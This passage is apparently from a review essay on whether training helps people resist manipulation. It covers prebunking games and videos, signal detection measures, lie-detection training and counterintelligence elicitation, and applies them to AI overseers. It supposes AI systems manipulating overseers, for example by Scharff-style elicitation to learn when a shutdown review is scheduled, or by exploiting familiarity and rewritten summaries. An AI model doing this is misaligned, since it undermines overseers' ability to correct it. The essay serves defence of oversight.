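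In the first experiment, students learned to tell legitimate uses of authority from illegitimate ones, and then judged a set of advertisements. They found advertisements with fake authorities less persuasive than untrained students did, and those with real authorities more persuasive. In a second experiment, the lesson carried over to advertisements the students had not seen in training, and it still had an effect later, outside the laboratory.

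The third experiment dealt with motivation. Most of the students thought that advertising influenced other people more than it influenced them, which gave them little reason to apply a lesson about resisting it. The researchers therefore compared two versions of the training with a control group. In one version, students read that people like them were vulnerable to fake authorities. In the other, students first saw an advertisement with a supposed stockbroker and wrote down how convincing they found it. They then looked back at their answers and read that anyone who had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing had fallen for a fake.

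The students who had seen their own mistake became the most resistant to advertisements with fake authorities. Students who were merely told that they were vulnerable did not clearly differ from the control group. Showing students their mistake seems to have worked as McGuire's threat was supposed to, though McGuire had exposed a weakness in the defence of a belief rather than in people's own judgement.

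The people who oversee an AI system are likely to know a good deal about how such systems deceive, and some may have written papers on it. That knowledge should help them spot technical falsehoods, but it also gives them an unusually good reason to assume that a course on manipulation is meant for other people. Telling them otherwise on a slide would probably achieve as little as it did with the students. This inference goes well beyond the data, because Sagarin and colleagues tested students judging advertisements, with nothing at stake.

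The phishing trials give another reason for caution, because embedded training also shows people their own mistake, yet it achieved little in San Diego. One difference is that the students read the explanation as part of the experiment, while most of the hospital's staff barely looked at theirs. The students' mistake may also have been harder to excuse, since an employee who clicks on a bad link can blame haste or a full inbox, but a student had thought about the answer and written it by hand. If that is right, a demonstration for overseers should catch them out in a judgement they had time to think about.

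### Games, videos and chatbots

Most modern programmes aim to protect the public against misinformation, and they need to be short, cheap and easy to distribute. They usually measure whether people can recognise manipulation in a quiz, and a few also measure what people believe afterwards. None puts a participant opposite someone who is trying to change a decision.

The best-known programme is *Bad News*, a browser game by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden. Players spend about 15 minutes building a following as producers of fake news, learning to impersonate official accounts, stir up emotion, polarise an audience, spread conspiracy theories, discredit critics and bait opponents. The idea is that people who have used a technique in a harmless setting will recognise it when others use it.

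In the first large evaluation, in 2019, about 15,000 players rated manipulative social media posts before and after the game and found them less reliable afterwards. The evaluation had no control group, and the players had chosen to take part. Melisa Basol joined Roozenbeek and van der Linden for a randomised trial the following year, in which 198 people played either *Bad News* or Tetris. The game reduced the perceived reliability of the manipulative posts by about d = 0.6 relative to Tetris, a large effect for 15 minutes of play. However, the trial measured recognition in a test, which is the second rung of the ladder, and the test used the same techniques that the game had just taught.

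Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues then moved to short animated videos, each about one technique, such as emotional language or the false choice. Laboratory experiments gave good results, and in 2022 they published a field test in which the videos ran as advertisements on YouTube. Within 24 hours, viewers and a control group answered one question, which asked them to name the technique in an invented headline. According to the summary in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, those who had seen a video did better by roughly 5 to 10 per cent. About 22,600 people answered, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test came unannounced on an ordinary day, which makes it more realistic than a laboratory quiz. But like the earlier experiments, it asked people to look for manipulation, so it did not measure whether they would notice it unprompted.

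The later study tested the method on Instagram. In February 2025 its researchers showed 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation, which used an invented headline linking yoga to a terrifying cancer. One to ten days later, users could answer a poll with one headline and two possible answers. Among poll respondents, 59.6 per cent of those who had watched the advertisement correctly identified the manipulation, compared with 38.2 per cent of the control group. The gap was about the same five months later, at 22 percentage points, though the respondents were probably different users.

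A gap of 21 points from 19 seconds of video is very large compared with the phishing results, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. Instagram's advertising tools did not allow random assignment. Users counted as trained only if they watched at least half of the video, as about 12 per cent of those reached by the advertisement did. They may already have been more interested in the subject or more attentive. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited answered the poll. The trained users' score is also less impressive because random guessing would be right half the time. Much of the gap comes from the control group, most of whom chose the wrong answer.

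The study includes one small behavioural measure, clicks on a link under the poll to more information about prebunking. People clicked on it in 0.31 per cent of views in the trained group and 0.11 per cent in the control group. This suggests that the training made users somewhat more curious, but it has no bearing on whether they resisted manipulation.

Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021), in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, went further by asking people whether they agreed with the manipulative message. They studied extremist videos on YouTube and identified three common techniques: hasty generalisation, appeals to emotion and polarisation. They made a five-minute training video that explained these techniques with general political examples and never mentioned Islam. Half of the 591 participants, all UK residents, watched it, and the other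 half watched a video about bitcoin. Everyone then watched either an anti-Muslim or a radical-Islamist video that the researchers had written using the same techniques.

| Measure | Scale | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reliable the video seemed | 1–5 | 2.30 | 1.95 |
| Agreement with its points | 1–6 | 2.92 | 2.67 |
| Likelihood of sharing it | 1–5 | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| Support for its ideas | 0–100 | 25.6 | 21.5 |

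The first three differences are statistically significant, but the difference in support narrowly misses the usual threshold. The effect on reliability was about 0.3 standard deviations and the effect on agreement about 0.2. So the training changed how reliable people found the message somewhat more than it changed whether they agreed with it, as one would expect if Fransen and colleagues are right that people can recognise manipulation and still be influenced by it. However, the two effects are too close for a study of this size to confirm that they differ.

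The participants also chose a video to watch next from a mock list that ran from harmless to extreme. The training had no effect on this choice, which was the experiment's closest measure of behaviour. Lewandowsky and Yesilada suspect that people didn't see the titles as a clear scale from mild to extreme. Someone who has just watched a film about misleading videos can also guess what the next questions are for, and may rate whatever follows more harshly. The researchers think this unlikely because other studies found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell true items from false ones, but their own experiment included no honest video to test this.

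*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in the last days before the 2024 US presidential election, that returned to McGuire's approach of answering particular claims. Each of the 5,432 registered voters was given one of two topics, illegal voting by non-citizens or errors in the voter rolls. The treatment group received refutations of two rumours on their topic, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. About nine in ten received them in conversation with a chatbot and the rest in an article. The control group read or chatted about a neutral topic, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real published articles that made the false claims.

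The voters rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10. After they read the articles, average agreement rose by about 0.2 points in the control group and fell by about 0.1 in the treatment group. The treatment reduced agreement by an estimated 0.32 points. The effect was 0.20 points when 4,385 of the voters answered again after the election, at least a week later. The treatment also raised confidence in the national election by 0.16 points at first, but no clear difference remained once people knew who had won.

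These changes are small, but the experiment has strengths that the quizzes lack. The attack was real material in circulation at the time, and the researchers measured belief twice. The experiment is at the same intermediate point on the ladder as McGuire's, with evidence that the effect on belief lasted beyond the day. However, the second survey did not include a new attack, so it shows that people's opinions of the rumours stayed lower, but not whether they would have resisted another attack. Agreement also fell for rumours on the topic that each person's materials had not covered.

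Unlike McGuire's students, many of the voters did not already hold the view that the treatment was meant to protect. Their average agreement with the rumours at the start was 4.7 out of 10, and among Republicans it was around 7. For many of them, the treatment worked by changing their minds. Training an overseer who already half believes that a system is safe will likewise involve some persuasion by the trainer.

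The chatbot was not clearly better than the article at reducing belief in the rumours, but the article group had only 624 people, so the study could have missed a small difference. Linegar and colleagues found stronger effects among people who engaged with the material by sending at least three messages to the chatbot or spending at least five seconds on the article. However, these people selected themselves, as did the hospital staff who finished their phishing exercise.

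In that experiment the chatbot explained why the rumours were wrong. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built a chatbot named Forty that argues with the learner. It begins by appearing to take the opposite side, puts forward common misconceptions and leads the person to refute them. Of the inoculation methods described here, this is the closest to practising an argument against an opponent, and it seems a natural model for training someone who may one day have to disagree with an AI system.

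The experiment was small, with 61 participants. Each completed four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. One lesson used the chatbot, one used an essay supporting the true belief, one had participants write refutations, and one gave no preparation. The order varied from person to person. A written attack on the belief immediately followed each lesson, and participants rated their certainty on McGuire's 15-point scale. Their certainty fell by 0.5 points after talking to the chatbot, 1.6 after writing refutations, 1.8 after reading the essay and 2.2 without preparation.

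The statistical evidence behind those averages is weak. An overall test of the four conditions did not find a significant difference (p = 0.09). Pairwise tests found a significant difference between the chatbot and no preparation, but not between the chatbot and either reading or writing. When the researchers measured each person's result relative to that person's loss without preparation, the chatbot did better than both reading and writing in pairwise tests, but the overall test was again far from significant. A model that accounted for differences between people and topics estimated the chatbot's benefit over no preparation at 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

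The averages are also hard to reconcile with each other. From the start of the lesson to the end, certainty fell by 1.35 points with the chatbot and by 0.54 with the supportive essay, which reverses their ranking. Szabó and colleagues removed outliers before their analysis, and if they did so separately for each measure, the averages would describe slightly different sets of people. Whatever the cause, the ranking depends on which two ratings are compared, so it is not a sound basis for choosing a method. Practising against an opponent is worth testing in a larger trial, with an attack that comes days after the lesson and from an opponent who can reply.

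## Does training sharpen judgement or only make people more suspicious?

Many prebunking experiments asked people to judge manipulative messages and showed them few or no honest ones, so participants could score well by calling everything manipulative. An overseer who did the same at work would reject true warnings. If the system reported that an update had disabled one of its safety checks, the overseer might take the report for a ploy and leave the fault in place. The overseer would also reject true reassurances and stop the system needlessly. After a few such shutdowns, colleagues might stop acting on that person's alarms.

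Overseers need discernment, the ability to tell manipulative messages from honest ones. Training may instead change their response bias, a general tendency to label messages manipulative or honest regardless of which they are. Better discernment and greater suspicion can both increase the number of manipulative messages that people catch, so researchers who count only those catches can't tell which one training produced.

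### Measuring discernment and suspicion separately

Psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a framework for decisions based on imperfect evidence. Suppose an overseer reads a series of messages and flags those that seem manipulative. The hit rate, H, is the share of manipulative messages the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of honest messages the overseer flags.

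The theory assumes that each message seems more or less suspicious to the overseer, who raises an alarm when the suspicion passes a threshold. Manipulative messages seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind, two formulas describe the overseer:

- Discernment: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value of d' is the distance between the averages of the two curves, and it is zero for someone who guesses. The value of c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a negative c means the overseer raises alarms readily.

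Suppose the overseer catches 70 per cent of manipulative messages before training and wrongly suspects 30 per cent of honest ones. Then d' is 0.52 − (−0.52), or about 1.05, and c is 0. The table compares this with the results of two imaginary courses and shows the outcomes for 1,000 messages if 5 per cent were manipulative.

| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
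| Hit rate (H) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Discernment (d') | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.68 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Correct alarms | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms | 285 | 399 | 190 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 11% | 9% | 17% |

The two courses would look equally good in a test that contained only manipulative messages. But course A only made the overseer more suspicious, and the overseer's alarms became slightly less reliable. Even after course B, which greatly improved discernment, about five alarms in six would be false, because honest messages are far more common than manipulative ones. In a quiz where half the messages were manipulative, 80 per cent of the alarms after course B would be correct, so a good quiz result is weak evidence of how reliable alarms will be at work.

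More suspicion is sometimes worth having. Course A catches five more manipulative messages but raises 114 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing one manipulation is more than about 23 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be true of a decision about shutting down a dangerous system. But a company that wants a lower threshold can tell its overseers to report anything doubtful and have someone check the reports. It needs a course only to make overseers better at telling manipulative messages from honest ones, which an instruction can't do.

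### The dispute over prebunking games

The evaluations of *Bad News*, the game in which players spread fake news, mostly compared average ratings of posts before and after play. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed the raw data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation. Some of the original studies had collected ratings of true posts but left them out of the main analysis. The randomised trial that used Tetris as a control had not reported those ratings at all.

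Instead of d', Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require bell curves of equal width. AUC is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a better rating than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discernment gives 1. The overseer in the example would have an AUC of about 0.77 before training, 0.77 after course A and 0.88 after course B.

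In the Tetris trial, AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among people who played *Bad News* and from 0.70 to 0.71 among those who played Tetris, but neither change was statistically significant. The *Bad News* players became clearly less willing to believe posts in general. The average changes from before to after across all five papers, in standard deviations, were as follows.

| | Prebunking game | Control | Difference |
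|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Suspicion | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The difference in suspicion is statistically significant but the difference in discernment is not, so the games seem to have worked largely like course A. The reanalysis doesn't rule out a small benefit to discernment, however. By a rough calculation from the reported test statistics, the true difference could lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.4.

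One of the five papers, the first large evaluation of *Bad News* (2019), did show some gain, with AUC rising from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of posts. The two true items were famous news stories that hardly anyone would doubt, so the game was likely to lower belief only in the fake ones. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data. The evaluation also had no control group, so it is weak evidence for either side.

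Taking the tests may have made people more suspicious. In the Tetris trial, 18 of the 21 posts were false, and participants who noticed this would sensibly have trusted the posts less the second time. That might explain why suspicion rose a little even in the control groups, but it doesn't easily explain the larger rise among people who had played the prebunking games, because both groups had rated the same posts.

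*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports a better test, with more true posts. Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated the Tetris trial with 24 false posts and 8 true ones, testing 353 participants in total. All four teams confirmed the original finding that belief in false posts fell after participants played *Bad News*. But across the teams, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false posts and by 0.51 for true ones. Discernment did not improve, and the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on discernment than if it had one.

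#### Why two analyses of the same data can disagree

The games' designers had also measured discernment, usually by subtracting the average rating of fake items from the average rating of true ones. A summary on The Communication Initiative, a website about development work, reports that discernment measured this way rose significantly in a later *Bad News* experiment by the designers. In the same experiment, AUC barely changed (d = 0.02).

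*Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) explains the problem with an example from Higham's career. After moving from Canada to Britain, he had to re-mark a batch of student essays because his usual average of 70 per cent was far too generous there. He changed the marks without changing his opinion of any essay. People who have just played a game about fake news may likewise change their ratings on a reliability scale without changing their opinion of the items they rate.

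Stricter rating can widen the gap between the ratings of true and fake items even when discernment stays the same. Higham and colleagues modelled a person with fixed discernment who rates items from 1 to 7. True items averaged 1.00 points more than fake ones when the person used the scale neutrally. The gap grew to 1.18 when the person became stricter and to 2.18 when the person used mostly 1s and 7s, while AUC hardly changed. A study that relies on the gap can therefore report better discernment when people have only started to use the scale differently.

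#### The later evidence

Later experiments with *Bad News* have given mixed results. In a 2023 study by Iyengar and colleagues, about 1,000 people at Indian universities improved by a substantial 0.45 standard deviations, even when measured by AUC. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, repeated the study with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the two sets in the opposite order. It found no significant change in discernment or suspicion. With a sample of that size, this result makes an improvement of 0.45 standard deviations very unlikely, but the study could easily have missed one of 0.1.

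In 2024 Leder and colleagues, including *Bad News* designers Roozenbeek and van der Linden, tried to improve the game by adding exercises in which players judged posts and learned whether they were right. Seabrooke and colleagues list the results by AUC. In an experiment with 2,558 people, those who only played the game became more suspicious (0.35) but no better at telling true from false (−0.05). Those who also did the exercises got very slightly better at it (0.06), and their suspicion rose less (0.16).

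Critics of the games also recommend practice with feedback, which they tested in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023). The 282 participants practised on true and fake headlines with feedback, played *Bad News*, or had no training. Discernment did not differ significantly between the groups.

The most comprehensive reply to the critics is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants using signal detection theory, as the critics had asked. Both the games and the videos improved discernment, and neither increased response bias. These results directly contradict the 2023 reanalysis and are based on much more data.

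The research team included Lewandowsky and van der Linden, two of the leading supporters of inoculation. In his newsletter article *Helping people spot misinformation*, Tom Stafford praises the team's methods but notes that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments shared a weakness, such as fake items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, combining them would not remove it. The objection also applies to the critics, because Higham and Modirrousta-Galian worked on both the reanalysis and the Indian study. The four Canadian replications came from neither group and support the critics, though only for *Bad News*.

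The new meta-analysis is strong evidence that inoculation does more than make people suspicious. It gives less support to any particular course, because *Bad News* on its own has repeatedly failed to improve discernment in studies with a good measure and a control group. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest this is partly because honest people also use many of the techniques in the game. Reputable newspapers, for instance, have covered some subjects in a highly polarised way. Honest messages from an AI system would use some of these techniques too. A true warning about a serious fault is likely to be urgent and alarming, so an overseer who has learned to treat urgency as a sign of manipulation may distrust it.

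### What happens to belief in true information

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies of inoculation with 42,530 participants in total. Inoculation made misinformation less credible to participants (d = −0.36) and real information more credible (d = 0.20). General suspicion would have lowered belief in both, so it cannot explain this result.

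The effects vary widely around this average, however. If the effects on belief in true information follow a bell curve with the spread that Lu and colleagues estimated, about a quarter of such programmes would make people believe true information less. The benefit for true information was strongest in studies of climate change, where the treatment often states the scientific consensus, and people are more likely to believe a fact they have just read. The programmes had no clear effect on belief in true health information (d = 0.05).

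Lu and colleagues also report that discernment improved by 0.20 across 12 studies. They defined discernment as the difference between ratings of real and false information, so Higham's objection applies to this figure. Seabrooke and colleagues add that the effects on real news were mostly negative in the studies both meta-analyses covered. The two meta-analyses may disagree mainly because Lu and colleagues included many kinds of inoculation besides games.

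Other ways of warning people about misinformation have clearer side effects. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, and news coverage about misinformation in survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false statements, but they also made true statements less credible. The study did not test inoculation, though Stafford counts it as evidence against inoculation. Its results are more relevant to a company that plans to send its overseers a list of warning signs, or regular reminders that AI systems can deceive. Such reminders might also reduce trust in accurate statements by AI systems.

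### Training people to detect lies

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in lie detection, because police officers and other investigators often receive training in it. In a typical experiment, people watch recorded statements, some true and some false, and decide who is lying. Untrained people do only slightly better than chance. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people judged 54 per cent of statements correctly, recognising 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths. If these were one person's results, with lies as the signal, they would give a d' of about 0.2, which indicates a poor ability to tell lies from truths, and a c of about 0.18, which indicates some bias towards believing what they hear.

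Training makes people slightly better at distinguishing lies from truths. Mark Frank and Thomas Feeley combined earlier experiments in 2003 and found that training raised accuracy from about 54 to 58 per cent. In 2016 Valerie Hauch and colleagues combined 30 studies with control groups and found an overall improvement of 0.33 standard deviations. In the studies that reported lies and truths separately, training made people better at recognising lies (0.42) but hardly any better at recognising truths (0.06).

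This is a better result than mere suspicion, which would have made people worse at recognising truths. In the earlier example, it would be like H rising from 0.70 to 0.80 while F stayed at 0.30. Discernment would rise from 1.05 to 1.37, and c would fall to −0.16, meaning the overseer would also be more suspicious.

The signs people learn to look for seem to affect which errors they make. Hauch and colleagues found that teaching signs of truthfulness instead of signs of lying improved only the recognition of truths. A course for overseers could therefore teach the features of an honest report, such as claims checkable against the system's records, along with the signs of manipulation.

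Courses on the content of statements worked better than courses on facial expressions, gestures or voice. This is encouraging for people who mostly read text, but it may not carry over to AI systems. Some content signs, such as the amount of detail in a story, are useful because human liars find detail hard to invent, whereas a language model can produce it easily.

An earlier meta-analysis reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In 2002, Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin applied signal detection theory to studies of trained people and experienced investigators, and found that they told truth from lies no better than untrained people but were more likely to judge others as liars. The analysis covered only a handful of studies, so the 2016 meta-analysis, which Meissner co-authored, is a better guide to whether training can improve accuracy at all. But the effect depends heavily on the training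 method. In a 1999 experiment by Kassin and Christina Fong, students who learned the signs of deception taught in a well-known police interrogation course judged suspects less accurately than untrained students did, and were more confident in their judgements.

Overconfidence of this kind would be dangerous in an overseer, who might stop looking for independent evidence. Neither d' nor c measures confidence, so researchers should also ask people how sure they are and compare their answers with their accuracy.

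### What a study has to report

A study of training for overseers should report hits and false alarms separately, along with d' or AUC and a measure of response bias. That requires honest messages in the test. The YouTube experiment on prebunking videos had none, as Higham and colleagues point out, so nobody knows whether viewers also began to see manipulation in ordinary headlines. The phishing trials have a similar gap, because clicks on simulated attacks don't show how many genuine messages staff ignored. In their advertising research, Sagarin and colleagues tested real authorities as well as fake ones, so they could rule out suspicion as the whole explanation.

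Some of the honest messages should look suspicious, for example by being urgent or contradicting the overseer's own view. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general suspicion from "myside bias", the tendency to accept information that fits one's existing views. An overseer convinced that a system is safe might believe its reassurances too easily and doubt its warnings too much. These two errors could cancel out and give a c of zero, so researchers should analyse warnings and reassurances separately.

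The test also needs enough honest messages. With only two, as in several *Bad News* experiments, a person's false-alarm rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and d' is undefined at 0 or 100 without a correction. Researchers would need about 290 judgements of honest messages in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in false alarms from 30 to 20 per cent. Fifteen people per group could provide these by judging 20 honest messages each, though researchers would need somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. A company with a few dozen overseers could run such a test if it randomly assigned some of them to take the course later.

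## What does the training of intelligence staff, soldiers and prison officers show?

The experiments on discernment asked people to judge messages one at a time. A spy or prisoner who wants something from a member of staff usually works more slowly. He gets to know one person, finds out what that person needs, and may wait months before asking for anything. Intelligence services, armed forces and prisons have trained their people against such adversaries for decades. An overseer's position is much closer to theirs than to that of an office worker with a full inbox.

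There is much less evidence on whether this training works than there is on phishing. An employer can send a fake parking fine to 20,000 people, but manipulation through friendship is hard to stage at that scale. Secrecy also limits the evidence, because an agency that publishes how its staff were fooled informs the people who want to fool them.

### From first contact to obligation

Counterintelligence is the work of protecting an organisation against foreign spies. Awareness training extends it to ordinary staff, mostly by describing how a typical approach develops. A stranger makes harmless contact, perhaps at a conference or on a networking site, and shows a flattering interest in the target's work. After some friendly exchanges, the stranger makes a small request, such as for a paid report based only on public information. Later requests move closer to protected information. By then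 the target may like the stranger, depend on the money, or have broken a minor rule that would be embarrassing to admit. Refusing gets harder with each step, because it means questioning everything that went before.

In April 2021 the British civil service launched a campaign about the online version of this approach. According to *Think Before You Link* (2021), by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), security and behavioural scientists designed it to protect people with access to sensitive information from hostile states that use fake profiles. CPNI was then the government's adviser on protective security. Its public guidance, *Think before you link*, explains that the people behind the profiles often pose as recruiters with an enticing opportunity. Staff learn to recognise a suspicious profile, realise the threat, report the profile and remove it from their network.

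CPNI's research for the campaign found strong parallels between these approaches and romance or financial scams. According to City Security Magazine's *Think before you link*, the person making the approach studies the target's behaviour and circumstances, tailors messages to them, and uses charm and flattery. An AI system that had worked with an overseer for months could have far more information to use in this way than a stranger on a networking site.

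American rules emphasize the duty to report. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in 2017, requires people with a security clearance to report contact with known or suspected foreign intelligence staff, as well as continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection or personal obligation. The Department of Defense requires its personnel to take counterintelligence training every year.

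An early report can stop the sequence before the target is under any obligation. Someone who has told a security officer about the first odd message has nothing to hide when the second arrives, and the officer, who isn't being flattered, can judge what the messages mean. But the duty to report only works if suspicious contact stands out from ordinary work. Overseers talk to the system as part of their job, so a rule to report every contact would produce a report every few minutes. A rule for overseers would have to name particular events, such as a request for more access or a request to keep something private.

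People may also fail to report what they notice. In a 2003 study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that supervisors and colleagues were willing to report a clear security breach but reluctant to report personal behaviour with no obvious connection to security. Such behaviour may be the only sign of gradual manipulation until late in the process.

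The campaign's suggestions for evaluation mostly concern awareness. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which replaced CPNI in 2023, suggests surveys or focus groups after the campaign. These can show whether staff remember the four steps and found the posters useful, which is the lowest level of outcome. To learn whether staff behave differently, an employer would have to send them convincing approaches from fake recruiters and compare the responses of those who had seen the campaign with the responses of those who had not.

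The campaign's wording may also be a weakness. The security journalist Mark Rowe, who praises the materials, quotes their warning that "No one is immune" and that it could happen to you. Sagarin and colleagues found that simply telling people they are vulnerable may achieve little.

### Giving away information without noticing

Elicitation means drawing information out of someone in what seems to be an ordinary conversation. An FBI brochure describes many ways to do this. Someone who wants to know the size of a team might guess that it has between thirty and fifty people and wait for the listener to narrow it down. Making a deliberate mistake can also work, because experts often find it hard to leave an error uncorrected. The brochure suggests deflecting such attempts by changing the subject, answering vaguely, or asking why the other person wants to know.

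The most closely studied method comes from Hanns Scharff, who interrogated captured Allied airmen for the German air force during the Second World War. Scharff was friendly and didn't press for answers. He told prisoners detailed stories that suggested he already knew almost everything. He made claims for them to confirm or correct, rather than asking questions, and showed no interest when he heard something new.

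Simon Oleszkiewicz, Pär Anders Granhag and Sebastian Cancino Montecinos tested the method in an experiment published in 2014. Sixty participants received information about a planned terrorist attack and played a source who wants to tell the police some of it but not too much. The interviewer used either Scharff's tactics or a mixture of open and specific questions. Participants revealed more new information when the interviewer used Scharff's tactics, but they underestimated how much they had revealed. Those who were asked the open and specific questions overestimated it.

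The same group's first test of the technique had been less favourable. Scharff's tactics, open questions and specific questions all produced about the same amount of new information. Participants who faced Scharff's tactics found it harder to tell what the interviewer was after. Both they and the people asked open questions believed they had revealed less than those asked specific questions. A later meta-analysis supports the main claims for the technique, which are that it draws out more new information, makes the interviewer seem better informed, and leads people to underestimate what they have given away.

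The underestimate makes sense if people don't count information they think the listener already had. Suppose a system says to an overseer that the team will presumably review its shutdown on Thursday, and the overseer replies that the review is on Friday. The overseer may feel they only corrected a detail, but if the system was guessing, it has now learned that there is a review and when it is.

The experiments compared ways of questioning people. The participants had no training in resisting these methods, no real secrets and nothing to lose, so the results don't show whether advice like the FBI's would help. They do show a weakness in any defence that relies on people reporting what they have disclosed, because people can't report a disclosure they didn't notice. Companies have an advantage over intelligence services here because they can record every conversation with an AI system and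 have someone else read the transcript, which isn't possible with a chat at a conference.

### Changing what trained soldiers remembered

Manipulation can also alter a person's memory. The US military runs survival schools that prepare personnel for capture, partly by teaching them to withstand interrogation and propaganda. Morgan, Southwick and colleagues used a Navy course to test whether false information could change trainees' memories of their own interrogation (*Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, 2013).

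The 861 trainees, all on active duty, had four days of classroom teaching, then an exercise in evading capture, then about three days in a mock prisoner-of-war camp. About 12 hours after arriving in the camp, each trainee faced an instructor alone in a lit room for around 30 minutes. Trainees had to keep eye contact, and the instructor could slap them or push them into a wall if they did not comply. They then went into isolation, short of food and sleep.

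About an hour after the interrogation, a researcher visited 85 trainees in their cells, handed each of them a photograph of a man and told them to look at it. The researcher asked whether the interrogator had given them food or a blanket, or had let them speak to other prisoners, and then took the photograph away. The man in it had not interrogated anyone. After release, these trainees and a control group of 158 looked at nine photographs, including one of the same man but none of their interrogator. The researchers told them that their interrogator might not be among the nine.

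In the control group, 53 per cent nevertheless picked someone, and 8 per cent picked the man in the photograph, about as many as would have by guessing. Among those who had seen the photograph in the cell, 76 per cent picked him.

The researchers planted other details through leading questions, such as one that asked trainees to describe the telephone in a room that had none. Another group watched a video of a propaganda talk that all the trainees had attended. The researchers had edited the video to show the instructors carrying weapons.

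| False detail reported | No misinformation | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone in the room | 10% | 98% |
| Military uniform on the interrogator | 22% | 85% |
| Weapon carried by the interrogator | 3% | 27% |
| Glasses on the interrogator | 3% | 20% |
| Weapons at the talk, video with unfamiliar instructors | 5% | 11% |
| Weapons at the talk, video with familiar instructors | 5% | 51% |

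The video had much more effect when it showed instructors the trainees knew. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people accept false information more readily from someone familiar or in authority. An AI system that an overseer has consulted every day for a year would be familiar, whether or not the overseer saw it as an authority.

Some of these figures probably exaggerate how far memory changed. One question gave a choice of two uniforms, green with red boards or blue with orange boards, and an exhausted trainee may have picked one just to finish the form. Morgan and colleagues could not tell whether trainees remembered the false details or had only come to believe them. The photograph is stronger evidence, because the later questions about it were neutral and trainees could answer that the man wasn't there. The paper's chi-square values are too small for the significance levels printed beside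 them, but the effect in the counts is large enough to leave little doubt that it is real.

The study shows that people with resistance training and military experience were still highly vulnerable to one form of influence. Morgan told the Yale Daily News (2013) that people assume "Oh, that wouldn't happen to me". The study does not show that the training is useless, because everyone in it had taken the course and we don't know whether untrained people would have done worse. The course was also meant to stop prisoners from giving in to their captors, and its published description mentions no lesson on how a photograph can distort memory.

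False memories can appear much later and with far less pressure. In *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013) interviewed soldiers two months after they returned from Afghanistan and mentioned an event that had never happened. The soldiers said they had not experienced it, but seven months later 26 per cent reported that they had.

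An overseer deciding whether to shut down a system will often rely on memory of earlier incidents. If the system has since summarised those incidents, the overseer may remember the summary and mistake it for a memory of the incident itself. Checking the original records would protect even an overseer who is bad at resisting suggestion, provided the system could not edit those records.

### The agents who worked for Cuba

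Intelligence officers also have to judge whether their sources are honest. In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a major in Cuban intelligence, defected to the United States and revealed that nearly all the agents the CIA had recruited in Cuba were secretly working for Fidel Castro's government. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012) put their number at four dozen over almost three decades, drawing on a book by a veteran CIA analyst.

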